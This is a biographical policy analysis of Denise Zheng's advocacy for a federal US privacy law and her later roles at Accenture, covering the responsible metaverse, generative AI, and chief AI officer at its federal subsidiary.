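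By September 2019, Congress still had not agreed on a privacy bill. On September 10, 51 chief executives wrote to congressional leaders, urging them to pass a national privacy law as soon as possible (Business Roundtable, 2019). Zheng cited the letter at Brookings the next day and explained what Business Roundtable wanted from the FTC.

The agency would get narrow authority to write rules on which data is sensitive and how companies must protect it. It could fine companies for a first offense. It could also approve codes of conduct, including ones drafted by industry groups, and issue guidance on questions such as how to remove identifying details from data. She argued that technology changes too fast for Congress to anticipate every situation.

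Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted the statute to settle as much as possible. She said elected representatives should decide what companies may do with data and what happens when they break the law, because nobody could know what rules the FTC would write. If those rules were weak, she said, Congress would have to start again in four or five years. She accepted that the agency could fill in narrower points, such as what counts as research.

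The two were not very far apart, since both accepted a mix of statute and agency rules. But there is a tension in Zheng's position, because she wanted the FTC to have narrow powers, and if Congress cannot foresee new uses of data, that is a reason to give the agency broad ones. Codes written by industry would fill some of the gap left by narrow powers, but Collins-Dexter's experience with Facebook suggests that the FTC would have to examine them closely before approving them.

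On data security, Zheng said her work on the Senate's 2010 cybersecurity legislation and at DARPA had taught her that a law should not prescribe particular security measures. She said Congress should require "reasonable safeguards" that depend on the risk and on how sensitive the data is, with allowance for what smaller companies can afford. Companies that share data with a contractor should ensure that the safeguards still apply to it. This position is probably the closest to a personal view in her public statements for Business Roundtable. It also fits the 2012 Senate bill, which let operators choose the technology.

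Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, thought she was too cautious. He said some precautions, such as not using "12345" as a password, are so basic that everyone should take them, and that it would be useful for the FTC to list them. His view is compatible with hers if the FTC maintains the list and Congress leaves it out of the law.

Zheng denied that industry wanted a federal law in order to "gut" California's before it took effect, and she did not expect Congress to act by then anyway. The denial may be sincere, but state laws were part of the motive, as she had told the Associated Press, and the preemption she wanted would have replaced California's law regardless. When the moderator closed by asking each panelist for the one thing they most wanted in a bill, Zheng chose a single federal standard, while Guliani wanted states to be able to set higher standards and added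 a right for individuals to sue.

### Federal privacy law in late 2026

At Brookings, Zheng thought Congress could pass a privacy law within a year and a half, or by March 2021. It still had not done so in late September 2026, according to *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026). Bills that failed in 2022 and 2024 would both have preempted many state laws. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a sponsor of the 2024 bill, had made a national standard the first of her four principles at Zheng's 2019 hearing.

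The latest attempt is the SECURE Data Act, which the Republican Brett Guthrie introduced in April 2026. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it on June 3 (Roll Call, *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing*, 2026). Opponents said the bill would create a weak framework that favored companies over consumers (Law360, *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*). Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that it would cap privacy protections and stop the state from responding to new technologies (Maui Now, *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act*, 2026).

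Business Roundtable supports the bill, and its main argument has not changed since Zheng's time. In a statement for the June hearing, it said the most important thing about the bill was that it "fully preempts state laws". It also praised the bill for building on "effective and proven" laws in states such as Colorado, Texas and Virginia. Complying with all of those laws at once may still be expensive, but that praise is some evidence for letting states go first, since Congress could copy what worked.

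Zheng was right that many states would act. Supporters of the bill counted 22 states with privacy laws by June, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Laws in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama take effect in 2027, and Vermont's follows in 2028. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of a federal law before the end of 2026 was "vanishingly small". David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, said some earlier bills had failed because lawmakers from California and other states refused to give up their own laws. Preemption, the provision Business Roundtable most wanted, has therefore been one of the main obstacles to the federal rights Zheng asked Congress for in 2019.

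## Accenture: from the metaverse to AI and data practices

Zheng probably joined Accenture in 2021. The company advises businesses and governments on technology, and builds and runs systems for them. In *Making Sense of the Metaverse*, an early 2023 interview on the Tech'ed Up podcast, she said she first led strategic initiatives for the chief executive, Julie Sweet. About a year after she joined, apparently in early 2022, Accenture launched its Metaverse Continuum Business Group. She was a managing director in the group by October 2022, so she can't have joined Accenture much later than the autumn of 2021.

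| Post at Accenture | Dates |
|---|---|
| Strategic initiatives lead for the chair and CEO | From about 2021, overlapping with the metaverse post |
| Managing director in the metaverse group and global lead for "responsible metaverse" | By October 2022, until some point in 2023 |
| Global lead for generative AI and ecosystem partnerships | From 2023 or early 2024 to April 2024 |
| Chief AI officer and head of the data and AI practice, Accenture Federal Services | From April 2024 until between May 2025 and January 2026 |
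| AI and data lead for US products clients | Probably by January 2026; her latest known post |

Little is public about Zheng's work for Sweet. She kept some of it when she moved to the metaverse group, still overseeing "various strategic initiatives" for the chief executive, according to a Metaverse Safety Week speaker page from that period. Sweet is also a trustee of CSIS, according to The Conference Board's *Julie Sweet*.

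### The responsible metaverse

"Metaverse" was a loose term for virtual worlds that people enter through headsets, phones or computers. Zheng described it on the podcast as a set of new interfaces and economies. The interfaces were virtual reality, which replaces a person's surroundings, and augmented reality, which adds digital objects to them. The economies depended on digital money and property, often recorded on blockchains. She expected many separate virtual worlds. She had first used virtual reality headsets around 2013 on Plan X, which was meant to let military operators move through a computer network as if it were a video game.

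In the group, she ran the business that sold metaverse services to software and platform companies, and led "responsible innovation".

Accenture's *Building a Responsible Metaverse* gives the company's fullest account of what it meant by "responsible." Zheng appears on its author page, and the web version, *How to build a responsible metaverse* (2023), names her as its writer. The report lists eight concerns: privacy, security, resilience, intellectual property, safety, sustainability, inclusion and well-being. It discusses identity under inclusion. It says companies should treat all eight as equally important, but advises them to start with privacy, security and safety.

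A headset can record a person's facial expressions and what they are looking at, which may reveal their mental state, and it can map the room they are in. Zheng wanted "privacy by default", with protective settings on unless the user changes them. Companies could base the defaults on what people already expect in physical places.

Her best example came from Accenture's virtual office, where two people talking quietly in a corner could not assume, as they could in a real room, that nobody across the room heard them. She wanted a "confidentiality bubble" that would give them that assurance.

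Privacy by default partly addresses Nuala O'Connor's 2019 objection that people cannot manage their privacy one company at a time, but here it was advice that companies could ignore. In an October 2022 podcast interview, Zheng said she still wanted a national framework with protections for consumers and consistency for companies (Ginsburg, 2022, *Regulating the Metaverse with Denise Zheng*).

Zheng said in the same interview that attacks cost very little compared with defenses, partly because companies had added security to the internet after building it. She wanted companies to build security into the metaverse from the start, so that attacks would cost more and defenses less.

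Moderators of an ordinary social network can review saved posts, but in a virtual world people harass each other through live speech and gestures. Accenture therefore expected moderation there to depend more on AI. Its report acknowledged that AI still misses context and that a system trained mostly on male gamers might not recognize abuse aimed at women. It recommended combining AI with human moderators and tools that let users protect themselves.

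Zheng's model for cooperation between companies was PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and others use to find child sexual abuse images. The comparison is limited because PhotoDNA recognizes copies of known images, and a method like this would miss a threatening gesture made for the first time.

Among people under 40, 73 percent wanted to be free to change their avatars, the figures that represent them, to look like anyone. People over 40 ranked enforced real names among the five safety features that would most affect their trust. A platform can't fully satisfy both groups. The report said only that some situations call for real identities, which leaves platforms with the difficult task of deciding when to require them.

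These figures come from Accenture's survey of 17,500 people in 19 countries in August and September 2022. On average, 55 percent expected the metaverse to be the same as social media at protecting their data, safety and privacy. The rest split almost evenly over which would be worse. On the podcast, Zheng described the majority as expecting it to be "just as bad" and said companies could still win over the others. This is a generous reading, because about half of the others already thought social media was worse and needed little persuading.

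More than 70 percent also said that strong privacy, safety and security would affect their willingness to take part, though survey answers may not match what people do. The report's list of platforms gives some reason to doubt that a lack of trust was the metaverse's main problem. Meta's Horizon Worlds fell from 300,000 users to 200,000 between February and October 2022, while Roblox, a gaming platform used mostly by children, had more than 55 million daily users.

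Accenture also had products to sell. The report advised companies to invest in a "universal digital wallet", which would let people carry money, objects and identities between virtual worlds, and disclosed that Accenture was building one. On the podcast, Zheng described virtual reality training for surgeons in Mexico and for staff at a large retailer. She said people at the retailer retained 70 percent more, but did not say compared with what. Accenture had brought 160,000 new employees into its virtual office, which shows that the technology could work at scale but not that it worked better than a video call.

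Accenture's responsible metaverse work continued after Zheng left it. Kathryn White signed the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Metaverse Privacy and Safety* (2023) as Accenture's responsible metaverse lead. Accenture later worked with the forum on *Metaverse Identity*, which drew on more than 150 experts and again recommended privacy and inclusive design. It is unclear whether Accenture still has a responsible metaverse lead.

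### Generative AI

Zheng next became Accenture's global lead for generative AI and "ecosystem" partnerships, meaning its alliances with technology suppliers. According to Workday's biography, she helped companies adopt new kinds of AI and use them more widely. No report or interview of hers from this job has been found.

Her earlier comments to Ginsburg are the closest substitute. She imagined films in which viewers could talk to AI actors, and AI that could enhance a person's avatar. She also expected a debate over whether the law should require AI bots to disclose what they are, but did not say which side she would take.

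### Chief AI officer for the federal business

Accenture Federal Services, the subsidiary that works for the US government, named Zheng its first chief AI officer in April 2024. Degges (2024), in *Denise Zheng Appointed Chief AI Officer of Accenture Federal Services*, reported the appointment on April 19 and gave her duties:

- develop AI tools
- expand partnerships
- create ethical frameworks for AI
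- build an AI team
- develop capabilities that suit the particular needs of government agencies

She also ran the subsidiary's data and AI practice, whose staff do this work for clients. The job was large but narrower than its title may suggest, since Accenture as a whole has its own chief AI officer. Lan Guan holds that post and leads more than 45,000 specialists, according to AI Magazine's *Top 100 Leaders 2026* (2026).

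The company also said Zheng would advance five "AI focus areas", which neither Degges nor CDO Magazine's *Accenture Federal Services Appoints Denise Zheng as Chief AI Officer* (2024) identified. They may simply be the five duties above. The other candidate is a blog post from a year earlier, Accenture Federal Services' *Generative AI in federal agencies* (2023), which set out five areas for agencies to concentrate on:

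- making better use of their data
- working with a variety of suppliers, to avoid dependence on one faulty or risky technology
- improving public services and employees' work
- using AI responsibly
- defending against hostile uses of it

The duties are the more likely answer, because the blog post was about what agencies should do and Zheng's focus areas belonged to the company. Either way, the blog's five areas are not evidence of her views, since a later company page credits them to Mike Thieme, the company's generative AI lead.

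In the brief statement on federal AI that Degges quoted, Zheng looked forward to "smart and safe adoption of AI" and saw "unlimited potential" for new strategies, better and more efficient services, and faster training of federal workers. She gave no example or figure. Workday's Federal Forum listed her as a speaker in 2024, and NACD published a speaker biography, but her remarks at either event do not appear to be public.

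The company's blog post was more cautious than her statement. The post called it "alarming" that developers did not fully control how generative AI behaved and were adding safeguards afterwards. It acknowledged that responsible use might make agencies slower than businesses to adopt AI, and suggested that they first test systems in isolated environments. It also recommended starting with the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Zheng had not yet joined the federal business when the post came out, though she may well have agreed with it.

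Accenture Federal Services stood to benefit if agencies adopted AI quickly. In the month Zheng was appointed, it opened a center with Google's public sector business to supply agencies with data and AI systems, including for classified work. That October the two launched a joint "solution factory", as reported in WashingtonExec's *Accenture Federal Services, Google Public Sector Launch Federal AI Solution Factory* (2024). The subsidiary also offered agencies its own generative AI platform, FedGenius.

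Accenture promoted the same message in later research. In Accenture Federal Services' *Velocity of Work*, 94 percent of federal leaders thought AI would help reduce costs, and 74 percent said their organizations were investing in or piloting AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These figures reflect officials' beliefs and plans and do not show that any agency saved money. It is unclear whether Zheng contributed to the research.

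### Selling AI and governing it

Of Zheng's federal duties, only her work on ethical frameworks was clearly governance, meaning the rules and checks on how an organization uses AI. Developing tools and running the practice were delivery work, expanding partnerships was business development, and building the team was mostly recruitment. Adapting systems to agencies' needs could include meeting security and legal requirements, but its main purpose was to make the systems useful to agencies.

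A month after her appointment, Accenture named Arnab Chakraborty, a longtime leader in its data and AI practice, as its first chief responsible AI officer. An internal program started in 2022 already tracked where the company used AI, assessed the risk of each system and monitored systems after their release. With Chakraborty's appointment, Accenture expanded its help for clients with policies, testing and compliance, including with the EU's AI Act.

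Chakraborty's side of the company was commercial too. Accenture announced that, according to its own research, only 2 percent of companies had fully put responsible AI into practice, and in the same release it offered to help the others do so. Chakraborty's services were meant to control AI systems, while Zheng's practice was mainly meant to build and supply them.

It makes sense for the head of a practice to write its ethical framework, because people who build systems know where those systems fail, and a framework from a distant office may never affect a project. But a practice earns money when clients go ahead, so its leader has a reason to write rules that few projects would fail. The important question is who could stop a project, and on what grounds. Accenture has not said whether Zheng or Chakraborty had that power over federal work, or how Zheng's frameworks fitted with the company-wide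 program. Without that information, her title is weak evidence that she governed AI in any strong sense.

### Her successor and the US products post

Garrett Berntsen succeeded Zheng at the federal business. GovCon Wire reported the appointment on January 26, 2026, and the company's site now lists him as chief data and AI officer.

Zheng's exact departure date is not public. Berntsen joined Accenture in May 2025, according to GovCon Wire's *Accenture Federal Services Names Garrett Berntsen Chief AI Officer*. Accenture Federal Services' undated page *Let data steer your mission* lists him as head of defense and intelligence AI and Zheng as chief AI officer, so she was still in that role after he joined. She therefore held the federal post for between 13 and 21 months.

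Berntsen had been deputy chief digital and AI officer at the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, and had held a similar job at the State Department. Zheng had not worked in government since 2014.

Zheng announced on LinkedIn that she had become AI and data lead for Accenture's US products clients. "Products" is Accenture's name for a group of industries that includes consumer goods, retail, manufacturing and drugs. Accenture does not appear to have published a start date or a job description, but the title suggests client work in a growing part of the business. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* on October 1 that Sweet named data and AI among the main sources of growth in a quarter when revenue reached $18.7 billion. No later change in Zheng's position had been found by early December 2026.
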